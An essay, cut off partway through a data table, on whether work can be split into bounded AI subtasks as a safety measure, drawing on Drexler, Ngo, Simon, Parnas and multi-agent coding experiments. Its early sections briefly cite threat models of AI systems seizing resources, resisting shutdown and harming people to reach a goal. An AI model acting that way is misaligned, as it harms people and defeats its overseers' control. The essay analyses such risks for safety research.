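# Can work be cut into bounded AI subtasks? Near-decomposability, modularity and their limits

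## The proposal that people keep the goal and AI does bounded tasks

Task decomposition means dividing work into smaller pieces that different workers can do separately. Factories, governments and software companies all depend on it. One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, uses it to limit powerful AI. Under this proposal, people keep the overall goal and make the large choices. AI systems carry out self-contained tasks, each with a stated output and a fixed budget, and no single system runs the whole project.

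The proposal responds to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that a very capable AI system with an open-ended goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. A system whose job ends when it delivers a list on Friday has much less reason to do either. But this protection applies only to the extent that valuable work can be divided into separate tasks. If each task requires constant knowledge of the others, a person or an AI system has to keep track of the whole job, and it may end up being an AI system. Since the 1960s, engineers, economists and students of organisations have studied how far work can be divided this way, mostly without AI in mind.

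### The terms, with a conference as the example

Suppose a scientific society wants to hold a three-day conference for 300 people. The *top-level goal* is the overall result the work should achieve, together with the trade-offs its owner would accept. Here the result is a meeting that brings the field together without losing money, and the society might give up a famous speaker rather than cancel the travel grants for students. Owners seldom write down these trade-offs, and often discover them only when they have to choose.

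A *bounded subtask* is a piece of work that has a stated output and limited time and resources, and that can be done without knowing or pursuing the top-level goal. For example, a conference organiser might ask for a list, by Friday, of five halls within a mile of the station that seat 300 people, are available in the second week of June and cost under £40,000. Whoever draws up the list doesn't need to care whether the conference succeeds.

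Two parts of the work are *interdependent* when the right choice in one depends on the choice made in the other. In planning a conference, for example, the date depends on when the main speakers are free, and the choice of speakers depends on the date. The number of parallel sessions also limits which halls are suitable, and the choice of hall limits how many sessions can run.

A *module* is a part whose elements depend strongly on each other and weakly on elements outside it. Catering is nearly a module, because the menu, kitchen staff, delivery times and list of allergies all depend on each other and hardly at all on who gives the opening lecture. A module's *interface* is everything that the makers of other modules may assume about it. For catering, that is only a headcount, mealtimes, a price and a room.

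*Integration* means joining the finished parts and resolving conflicts that the maker of any one part could not see. Suppose the programme committee schedules the poster session in the foyer at half past twelve, and the caterers, thinking the foyer is free then, plan to serve lunch there. Both groups followed their instructions. Someone who can see both plans has to notice the clash and know enough about the goal to decide which should move.

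### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, set out the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He described a growing stock of AI services, such as translation, engineering design or laboratory work, which people combine as they need them. One of the services is the development of new services, so the stock can in time cover nearly everything people want done. Drexler called this model comprehensive AI services. Most writing on superintelligence at the time pictured a single agent with a goal of its own.

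Drexler describes a service as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He writes that a developer would normally fix the purpose, the scope of action, the resources and the permissible side effects in advance. For example, self-driving software controls particular cars, usually on particular streets. A future system for cancer biology would run experiments in particular laboratories, and a different system would write up the results.

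These limits apply to what a system does, not to what it knows. Drexler's favourite example is translation, which improves with deep knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology, though the task is only to turn one text into another and then stop. His definition is therefore looser than the one given above for a bounded subtask, since it allows a service to know what the larger project is for.

Drexler expects practical tasks to be bounded in this way partly because clients order bounded work. An engineering client, for example, has finite materials, time and money, and wants a result limited in space, time and value. Another reason is that developers keep the systems that do a task well and cheaply. Activity outside the task uses time and computing power, so the pressure to improve a service also removes irrelevant activity. This selection argument is persuasive once somebody has set a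 bounded task, but it doesn't show that everyone will set one. Drexler also concedes that organisations using bounded services may themselves chase power and resources without limit.

The most important part of his answer for decomposition is that "both information flow and knowledge naturally cluster in real-world task structures." A chemicals company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but would gain little by merging the daily work of the four. Managing them together is another task, and he thinks the knowledge it requires overlaps only slightly with what the specialists know.

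Drexler supports this proposal mostly by pointing to how companies already work. He also cites a 2017 machine translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks started out alike and specialised during training. This is good evidence that division of labour is useful, but weaker evidence for the proposal, because the specialities were odd mixtures of grammar and meaning that a human manager would be unlikely to choose and might struggle to supervise.

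Drexler's report uses cancer research to show how work could be divided among AI systems. The AI researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system that was told only to cure cancer and might steal resources or kidnap test subjects to do it. Drexler replies that nobody would develop such a system as one piece. Biomedical research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and managing projects, and it also involves patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures. Different AI systems could take on different technical and managerial tasks. People would still oversee the work, as law and research ethics already require, and AI tools would direct their attention to the plans that need it.

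### What Drexler holds now

The report appeared just before large language models showed how much a single system could do. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general these models would become, but maintains that the broader picture still holds. He now argues that generality is one more specialised role. Large models interpret requests, keep track of context and assign work, while smaller models provide in-depth expertise in particular fields.

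Drexler supports this with a calculation. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model has more parameters to adjust and also needs more text to learn from. The computation needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, which together hold ten times as many parameters. Drexler acknowledges that this leaves out the work of coordination, since someone must choose the specialists, carry context from one to the next and manage the flow of work. He thinks that this extra work held specialisation back in the past and that AI systems will increasingly take it over.

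An *orchestrator* is the person or AI agent that divides the work, assigns the parts and joins the results. Giving this role to an AI system changes the proposal considerably, because the system would be much closer to the top-level goal than a translator is. Drexler warns that a model specialising in orchestration could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities of its own.

Drexler's current position is clearest in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), a January synthesis of two years of essays. In this framework, competing AI models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans, with AI advice on the trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan as a set of bounded tasks, each with fixed powers and a fixed budget, and other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler takes the pattern from large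 human institutions, which have put spacecraft on the Moon although no one person understood the whole project. He still holds that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power, since finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective.

### Ngo's objection

In January 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Drexler's model, arguing that many complex tasks do not split easily into separable parts. His example was the critique he was writing. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind a whole impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and broad background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. Ngo could not see how several services would share such an understanding, or how a service that had it would work with another that wrote the essay.

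Understanding and writing are interdependent. The writer's understanding determines what they write, and when an argument fails on the page, the writer learns that their understanding was wrong. An interface between the two would have to carry the whole impression repeatedly.

Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least be able to understand, the role and interfaces of each part of an intelligent system. He did not deny that such systems have parts, as the brain does. He argued that systems that learn their own internal divisions in training were already outperforming systems that people had divided by design, because people do not know what the best divisions are. He summarized the difficulty as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

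Drexler's report gives a partial answer: a complex task has its structure whether or not anyone describes it, and "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." That is true, but it doesn't refute Ngo's point that a task may have a great many parts that all need to exchange information constantly.

A stronger reply draws on Drexler's essay about "open agencies", his name for organisations of AI systems in separate roles. He notes that dividing labour does not imply dividing competence, and that a very capable model could fill any of the roles. So one system could write Ngo's entire essay, with the whole impression in its memory, and the job would still be bounded. The system would produce one text by a certain date, and a person would read it and could throw it away.

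This seems good enough for an essay, but it is less reassuring as the indivisible piece grows. A company's founder also works from an impression that shifts with every decision, but over years and thousands of choices. If such work can't be divided, the smallest piece anyone can give an AI system is most of the project, and the system can't do it well without weighing the owner's trade-offs. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo is therefore about how large the pieces that are hard to divide are, and how much is lost by dividing them anyway.

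### The argument in four premises

The proposal works as a general way of limiting AI only if all of the following are true, at least roughly.

1. Most valuable work splits into parts with short specifications.
2. A worker can do each part well without knowledge of the whole goal.
3. People can afford to do the cutting and joining.
4. Cut work is not so much worse or dearer that rivals who leave it whole win.

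Herbert Simon's theory of near-decomposability, which concerns systems with weak ties between their parts, gives a general reason to expect that much work can be split. For direct evidence, engineers can list the decisions in the design of an engine or a program and mark which ones depend on which others. Records of what firms buy from outsiders also help, because a contract shows that two parties could specify the work briefly enough to write it down. In the conference example, the catering, badges and website would separate cleanly, but the theme, speakers and date would not.

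A short specification can still leave out something the worker needs. The society asks for the cheapest hall with 300 seats and gets one that a wheelchair user cannot enter. A person who knew that the meeting was for the whole field would probably have asked about the stairs. Experiments can measure the resulting loss of quality by giving one worker all the information and another only a summary, then comparing their results. Faults found when the parts are integrated are also evidence of it. In a softer version of the premise, AI systems know the goal as background but leave every decision about it to people. This would recover some of the quality, but people would have to rely on the systems to leave those decisions alone.

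Dividing work into subtasks and combining the results mostly takes skilled attention. This effort is reflected in the budgets of modular projects, the hours managers spend on coordination and the human time that a team of AI agents uses. There is also a trade-off between limiting this effort and improving the quality of the parts. A 200-page brief might let the caterers get everything right, but it would take the organisers longer to write than the catering itself would take. Drexler's orchestrating models would relieve people of much of this work, but would reopen the question of who decides how to divide the task.

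Even if dividing the work this way is possible and practical, competition may lead firms to abandon it. Ngo describes a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, which leaves the firm with no commercial reason to keep the executive. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people towards direct AI control in missile defence and financial trading. He argues that strategy leaves time to deliberate, and that a system able to make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options, so the firm loses little by leaving the choice to a human. Neither estimates the competitive penalty for dividing the work. Trials that give a divided team and a single agent the same task and budget can measure it, and the record of industries in which modular products competed with integrated ones shows how large a penalty buyers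 have accepted.

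## Near-decomposability: strong ties inside parts, weak ties between them

The main theoretical reason to expect that valuable work can be split comes from Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he described a complex system as one with many parts whose interactions make the whole hard to predict, even for someone who knows how each part behaves. He argued that such systems, including ones as different as cells, companies and books, usually take the form of a hierarchy.

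Simon used the word "hierarchy" more broadly than most people do. He meant a system made of subsystems, which are made of smaller subsystems, and so on down to parts that need no further division for the purpose at hand. No part has to command another. Cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, while a book has chapters, sections, paragraphs and sentences. A company's official chart shows one hierarchy, and a record of who talks to whom would also show one, made up of clusters of people who deal mostly with each other.

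These clusters are the natural candidates for bounded subtasks. Simon gave one argument for why complex systems tend to have them and another about how systems with them behave.

### The two watchmakers

Simon begins with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current assembly, so he prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

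Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten uninterrupted additions at a time, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. However, he has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself.

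Simon estimated how much longer Tempus takes by multiplying three ratios:

- Tempus completes one assembly per watch and Hora completes 111, which gives 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus the work of about 100 parts and Hora the work of about five, which gives 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Simon gave the product as about 4,000, which is roughly twice the correct answer. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong, and sets out a correct one. Let q be the chance of adding a part undisturbed, here 0.99. Adding the next part takes 1/q tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to have all the earlier parts in place. If S(n) is the expected number of steps needed to assemble n parts, then S(n) = (1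 + S(n−1))/q, with S(0) = 0. The solution is

S(n) = (q⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − q).

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this gives 2,316,257 steps. For Hora, with n = 10, it gives about 10.6 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for all 111. Hora is therefore about 1,970 times as fast.

The mistake is in Simon's factor of 20. It is the ratio of the work Tempus and Hora each lose when the phone rings, but Simon multiplied it by the number of attempts, as though the phone ended every attempt. Nearly all of Tempus's attempts do end that way, but nine in ten of Hora's succeed, and a successful attempt takes him ten steps, not the five that Simon's factor assumes. An average attempt takes Tempus 100 steps and Hora 9.6, so the factor should be about 10.5.

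An error of this size doesn't weaken Simon's argument. The formula also shows that Hora's advantage depends strongly on how often the phone rings. If it rings once per 1,000 parts instead of once per 100, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only one and a half times as fast. If it never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join his assemblies. In this model, dividing a job adds a fixed number of steps, so it saves time only if the work is interrupted often enough.

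Simon argued that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms along the way. Most complex systems should therefore be hierarchies, because only hierarchies have had time to appear. He thought that solving problems was similar. A burglar who blindly tries combinations on a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and will need only about 500.

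Someone who hands out parts of a job needs a way, like the click, to judge one part before the others are finished. In the conference example, the organisers can check a list of halls against their criteria as soon as it arrives, but they can't judge the theme this way because its success depends on the speakers it attracts.

### Heat in a building

To explain how hierarchies behave, Simon described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but not perfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

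Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the ties between its parts are weak compared with the ties inside them, but not absent. He summed up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions.

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the other parts.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

"Aggregate" means that the details inside a part no longer affect its neighbours. Once the cubicles in a room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures.

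Simon took these propositions from a mathematical result published the year before in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961). The result covers systems in which a table of the ties between all the elements has large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal and only very small numbers elsewhere. Such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with one overall system that has a single variable for each subsystem. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) proves the result for tables of probabilities. When the same table is applied repeatedly, the blocks settle first and the whole settles later.

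This result is encouraging for anyone who wants people to stay in charge of the overall goal. A person could follow the whole by reading one figure per part and leave the inside of each part to whoever works there. Simon thought organisations already run roughly like this, with departmental boundaries in place of the walls. He noted the general belief that more senior executives plan further ahead. This fits a division of work in which senior executives handle slow changes between departments and the departments handle fast changes inside them.

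### Four rooms in two pairs

An example with four rooms shows where the two speeds come from and how they can disappear. Rooms A1 and A2 form one pair, and B1 and B2 form the other. At each step, a room's new temperature is a weighted average of the old ones. Its partner has a weight of 0.4, each room in the other pair has a weight of e, and the room's own old temperature makes up the rest. With e at 0.01, the weights are:

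| | Old A1 | Old A2 | Old B1 | Old B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New A1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| New A2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| New B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| New B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the new difference between A1 and A2. The B rooms' terms cancel, leaving 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18 of the old difference. Each pair's new average temperature is 0.98 of its own old average plus 0.02 of the other pair's, so the difference between the two averages shrinks to 0.96 of its old value. These two factors are eigenvalues of the table. For any e, they are 0.2 − 2e within a pair and 1 − 4e between pairs.

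Suppose A1 and A2 start at 30 and 20 degrees, and B1 and B2 at 20 and 10. The two temperatures in each pair then differ by 10 degrees, and so do the pairs' averages.

| Step | Within a pair, e = 0.01 | Between pairs, e = 0.01 | Within a pair, e = 0.2 | Between pairs, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 9.6 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 8.8 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

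With weak ties between the pairs, the partners are nearly equal after three steps, while the difference between the pairs has shrunk by only about a tenth and takes 17 steps to halve. With e at 0.2, the difference between partners and the difference between pairs both shrink to a fifth of their size at every step. (The minus sign means the warmer partner has become the cooler one.) The partners no longer even out before the pairs do, so it makes little sense to treat the pairs as parts.

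Even at e = 0.2, each room exchanges twice as much with its partner as with any other single room, but it exchanges as much with the two rooms outside its pair combined as with its partner. Many weak ties can add up in the same way. If the building had twenty pairs instead of two, with e still at 0.01, each room would have 38 weak ties. Differences between pairs would then shrink to 0.6 of their size each step instead of 0.96, and would halve in less than a step and a half. Similarly, someone planning a large project might correctly find that no two teams depend much on each other, but wrongly conclude that the teams can work separately.

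### Short tasks and long ones

Suppose someone responsible for the A rooms in the original example, with e at 0.01, ignores the B rooms. They would predict that both A rooms settle at 25 degrees and stay there. This prediction is good at first, since the true average is 24.8 degrees after one step and 24.4 after three. But after 50 steps it is 20.6. Even though the wall between the pairs hasn't changed, ignoring what is on the other side may be safe for a short task but not for a long one.

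Ando and Simon presented their result as a justification for ignoring weak links when economists study one market at a time. But Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, who restated the theorems for biology in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, pointed out that a description in terms of whole parts is accurate only over certain periods, which depend on how fast the system changes. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) expressed the size of the approximation error as a function of the strongest coupling between parts and some properties of the parts themselves.

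An AI system that builds the conference website in an afternoon can ignore the programme committee, but one that maintains the site for six months can't, because speakers drop out and sessions move. It needs either a stream of updates from the committee or enough knowledge of the committee's plans to anticipate changes. The time limit on a bounded subtask therefore restricts what a system can do and also keeps the work short enough that the rest of the project hardly affects it.

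Stronger ties can change what happens in a system as well as how fast it happens. In *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, Bousquet and Slotine (2015) analysed a building with two floors and two rooms on each. They imagined an air-conditioning system meant to bring one room on each floor to the same temperature, but the installer has swapped the thermostats, so it drives the two temperatures apart. They calculated a critical strength for the ties between the floors, below which the building is sure to behave approximately as the sum of its parts.

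In the simulations, the building behaved as expected at half the critical strength. At two and a half times, it could come to rest in several different states, none of which the floor-by-floor approximation had predicted. At five times, it was often unstable. Checking each floor separately would have given an engineer no warning of this.

In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers doubted for a similar reason that complex systems are as close to decomposable as Simon hoped. He called the assumption "a little optimistic" because the ties that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Bousquet and Slotine's result partly answers him, since their method covers nonlinear ties and still finds a range in which the parts are nearly separate. But telling whether a system is inside that range requires knowing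 how strong its ties are, and few people who divide up a project have measured that.

### Where the parts come from

When Simon's parable begins, Hora has already designed a watch that can be built from stable pieces. Simon doesn't describe how Hora found the design or how long it took. Anyone who wants to divide a new piece of work still has to find such a design.

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are an extremely small fraction of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in the real world. In an economy, for example, the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others and on some overall figures, such as the average price level. He made one exception for consumption, which has strong links to most industries.

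Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that tables of the ties in real complex systems usually lack the neat diagonal blocks of Simon's building example. Yang proposes sorting the ties into strong, weaker and weakest, and looking for clusters at each level. An analyst has to decide where one level ends and the next begins, based on knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem requires, so two analysts with different purposes could reasonably divide the same system into different parts.

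Simon also suggested that we may mainly notice the systems we can take apart. If there are important systems without a hierarchy, he wrote, they may largely escape our understanding, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He thought evolution was at least half the reason the world looks hierarchical, and left the rest open.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses his examples as evidence about work. People have already managed to describe cells, companies and books in parts. Work that nobody has found a way to divide tends not to appear in a list of tasks, and people attribute it to one person's experience or good judgement.

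Whether a system is nearly decomposable also depends on the processes acting on it. Shpak and colleagues studied how populations evolve when some combinations of genes do better than others. When change came only from infrequent point mutations, a wide range of cases showed the two speeds that Simon and Ando described. When organisms also recombined their genes, the condition for near-decomposability was hard to meet.

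A system can be nearly decomposable once people have built it even if it was not while they were designing it. A conference is another example. On the day, the caterers and session chairs hardly need each other. Months earlier, during planning, the choice of hall and the number of sessions depended on each other, and both affected how many people would need lunch.

Egidi and Marengo's *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability* highlights a distinction in Simon's last writings between small stable parts that combine into larger ones, as in the watchmaker parable, and parts made by dividing a whole. The second kind is more common in economic life. People have to guess where to divide the whole, and when they then treat the pieces as independent, they almost inevitably overlook some of the ties between them.

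Marengo and Dosi show how such a guess can fail in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*. In their model, a solution is a series of on-off choices. Each worker controls some of the choices, tries changing them, and keeps a change if it improves the overall result. In one example with three choices, the best solution is on-off-off and the second best is off-on-off. If three workers control one choice each, a team that reaches the second-best solution stays there, because any single change makes the result worse. If one worker controls the first two choices and another controls the third, the first worker can change both at once, so the team can reach the best solution from any starting point.

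But knowing that the first two choices belong together requires knowing how the combinations compare, which is most of the original problem. Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the best division is harder than solving the problem itself. They also tested randomly generated problems and found that "a little bit of interdependence spread across the set of components" was enough to make most of the problems practically impossible to divide without risking missing the best solution. The many weak ties in a building with twenty pairs of rooms have the same effect.

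Random problems are a harsh test, though, and so is requiring the best solution, since most clients will accept a good one. Marengo and Dosi allow for this by looking for divisions that keep the most important ties inside parts and let minor ones cross between parts. With smaller parts, workers then reach a decent solution sooner but are more likely to get stuck there.

Which of these effects matters more depends partly on how stable the problem is. In a model of the same kind, Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2007) found that dividing a complex problem more finely than its structure warrants is an advantage when the problem stays the same, but that searching part by part is inefficient in the long run when the problem changes often. In the parable, frequent phone calls favour Hora, but they only interrupt the assembly and never change the design of the watch. If customers kept asking for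 a different watch, Hora's assemblies might no longer fit together.

Systems that people design often start without a hierarchy and acquire one later. In Saltzer's examples from computing, early file systems kept all their files in one flat list until the designers of the Multics operating system arranged the names in a hierarchy, and the World Wide Web had no hierarchy until Yahoo sorted sites into a directory. Saltzer warns that finding the right hierarchy can be very hard, because thousands of wrong ones look equally plausible. So an owner who wants to hand out bounded subtasks can't count on the parts already existing, and may have to do much of the design work first.

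## Information hiding: what the maker of one part must know about the others

The best-known rule for dividing software into parts comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University. Textbooks of the time told programmers to divide a program into small modules with clear interfaces, but usually not where to divide it. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), Parnas divided one small program in two ways and examined how changes to the program would affect each division.

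By "module" he meant a responsibility assigned to a person or group, not a piece of running code. The 1971 version of the paper calls it a "work assignment unit". He was therefore asking what a person with one assignment needs to know about the others, which is close to the question about bounded subtasks.

### The keyword index program

The program makes a keyword index, which libraries once used so that readers could find a title by any word in it. It reads a list of lines and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. Then it prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. A conference talk called "Heat in Buildings" would get three entries:

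- Buildings Heat in
- Heat in Buildings
- in Buildings Heat

A good programmer could write this program in a week or two, so nobody would need to divide it. Parnas treated it as a large project because a really large one would not fit in a paper.

Based on small experiments, he thought most programmers would make each processing step a module. The input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each unit of storage. The circular shift module makes a table showing where each shift starts. The alphabetizing module makes another table with the same entries in alphabetical order, and the output module uses the tables and the stored lines to print the index. A master control module runs the others in turn.

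In his alternative, each module hides a decision. A line storage module keeps the lines and offers the other modules a few functions. One can return, for example, the third character of the second word of line 12. The people who write the other modules can use it without knowing where or how the lines are stored in memory. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, which work as if it held a full list of them, whether or not it does. The alphabetizer has a function that gives the index of the shift that comes, say, tenth in alphabetical order. Input, output and master control do much the same jobs as before, but use these functions to do them.

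Both divisions could produce the same running program, with the same tables and methods, but they differ in what each programmer has to know to write or change it.

### Five changes

Parnas listed five decisions that someone might well want to change later, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Division by processing step | Division by hidden decision |
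|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of storage | Every module | Line storage |
| Making a table of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Alphabetizing the whole list in advance | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

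When each step is a module, all the modules read the stored lines directly, so changing how the lines are stored affects every module. The output module also needs a finished alphabetical list. If each module instead hides a decision, no other module depends on when the alphabetizer sorts, so its programmer could switch to sorting on demand without telling anyone.

Dividing by step also delays the start of separate work. The groups have to design the layouts of the shared tables together, because these layouts are the interfaces and the efficiency of every module depends on them. In the other division, the groups mainly have to agree on the functions' names and inputs. Its drawback is that a program that calls a function for every character can run slowly. Parnas thought that programming tools could avoid this by inserting the function's code wherever another module calls it. Later researchers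 used Parnas's example to estimate how much the freedom to change one module is worth.

### Foreseeing what will change

Parnas concluded that designers should not start from a flowchart of the steps. They should first write down which decisions are hard to make or may well change later, and then design each module to hide one of these decisions from the other modules.

The same rule applies outside software. Suppose the society divides conference registration by step. One worker collects names in a spreadsheet, another prints badges from it, and a third uses it to count meals. If the first worker adds rows for guests who come only to the dinner, the badges and the lunch count will both be wrong. Under Parnas's rule, one worker would keep the records and answer questions such as how many vegetarians will have lunch on Tuesday, so nobody else would need to see the spreadsheet.

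But information hiding works only if someone foresees which decisions will change. The society could hide the choice of caterer behind a headcount and a list of mealtimes, and then replace the caterer easily. If it moved the whole meeting online, that interface and most of the others would be useless.

In *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (2002), Parnas wrote that intuition is not enough to predict what will change. He had sometimes hidden a fact because he expected it to change, and later learned of fundamental reasons why it never would. Designers also make the opposite mistake of treating something as fixed when it can change, such as the length of local phone numbers. The analysis takes time, and a manager has little reason to pay for it when the savings will go to someone else's maintenance budget.

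Even Parnas's own example revealed too much. In the 1972 paper, he admitted that he had specified the order of the shifts without needing to. This ruled out a circular shifter that produces them in alphabetical order from the start. Thirty years later he described another flaw, which he said only one person had ever noticed. Every module relied on the lines being strings of words and the words being strings of characters. A faster program would sort the words once, replace each with a number for its alphabetical rank, and then compare numbers instead of text. That improvement would require changing more than one module.

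### Assumptions nobody wrote down

In 1969, during a year at the electronics company Philips in the Netherlands, Parnas saw how much trouble one team's assumptions about another team's module can cause. Over lunch, Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file involved. Johan drew the layout of a block of data on a napkin. Jan's team filed the napkin in a binder and made copies.

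Months later, Johan's side changed the layout, and he forgot about the napkin. Jan's team kept using the old layout, and the two products did not work together when the company integrated them. Parnas had felt at the time that the drawing was a mistake, but he admitted that Jan needed some information to do his job and that he couldn't suggest anything better.

Parnas found an answer in a class project. He divided it into five modules and assigned each to about four students, who each had to build their own version by a different method. Any version of a module had to work with any version of the others, which allowed 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Parnas tested 25 at random, and eventually they all ran. The students didn't know which combinations he would test, so they could rely only on the written interface.

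This suggests a way to check a bounded subtask before giving it out. If another worker could do it by a different method and the rest of the project would still fit, then the specification includes everything that others rely on. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, put a similar condition into mathematics for programs written by AI agents. They count the tests that a person must supply to be sure of getting an acceptable program with parts 1 to k:

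tests needed = N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₖ + J

Here Nᵢ is the number of tests that define acceptable behaviour for part i. J is the number of further tests on the whole program that rule out bad combinations of acceptable parts. J is zero only if every combination of acceptable parts makes an acceptable whole. In that case, separate agents can build the parts at the same time without risk of conflict. In the conference example, the clash over the foyer made J greater than zero.

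Reducing J to zero can require long specifications. The 1971 version of Parnas's paper fully defines the interfaces of line storage, the circular shifter and the alphabetizer, including what happens when a call refers to a line that doesn't exist. These definitions take six pages for three parts of a program that one person could write in a week or two. An interface specification is therefore short relative to the part it describes only when that part is large, which makes it harder to keep both the tasks and their specifications small.

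An interface can also be missing entirely. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had a team of AI agents build an interpreter for Lua, a program that runs code written in that language. The main agent built the core and left the nine standard libraries to subagents. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were currently running, and no agent provided it. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those tests depended on the missing access. The comparison used one run of each kind, but it shows how every agent can complete its assignment without any of them building a connection the parts need.

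### The Specification Gap experiment

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) measured how much goes wrong as a specification leaves more out. In each of 51 tasks, AI agents had to write a Python class, which combines data with functions, called methods, that use it. One class keeps student records, with methods for adding a student, adding a score and finding the student with the highest average. A method called the constructor sets up the initial data.

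In the paired condition, two agents wrote alternate methods of the same class without communicating. Chacón Sartori told one always to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which find an item by a label instead of its position. He then pasted their methods into one class and tested it. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

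The agents received one of four levels of specification. The figures are the average share of tests passed.

| Specification | Single agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions that name the data structures, with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the names of the methods and their inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

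Scores in both conditions fell about 33 points from the fullest specification to the barest, and pairs scored roughly 30 to 35 points below single agents throughout. In the student records task, one agent given only the names stored the students in a list, while the other wrote methods for a dictionary, so the combined class passed none of its 31 tests. A single agent with the full specification passed 30. Results were much the same with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pairs fell from 61% to 25%.

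Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could repair the damage. In 53 tasks, pairs worked from the bare names and a merging agent combined their code. When the merging agent also had only the bare names, the combined code passed 52.7% of tests. When it had the full specification, the code passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent with that specification. An automatic report of conflicts between the two halves made no difference to the merging agent with bare names, which still didn't know which version was right. The report lowered the score of the merging agent with the full specification to 82.3%.

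This is strong evidence for the value of a full specification, but weaker evidence about how easy integration is. Quality recovered because the merging agent had the description of the entire class and was free to rewrite any of it, so it could do nearly the same job as the single agent.

The main comparison was also uneven. The single agent saw the constructor, which shows whether the class keeps its data in a list or a dictionary, while the pairs saw a blank in its place. To separate the two effects, Chacón Sartori ran another 50 tasks in which either kind of worker might or might not see the constructor. These are the averages over all four levels of specification:

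| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
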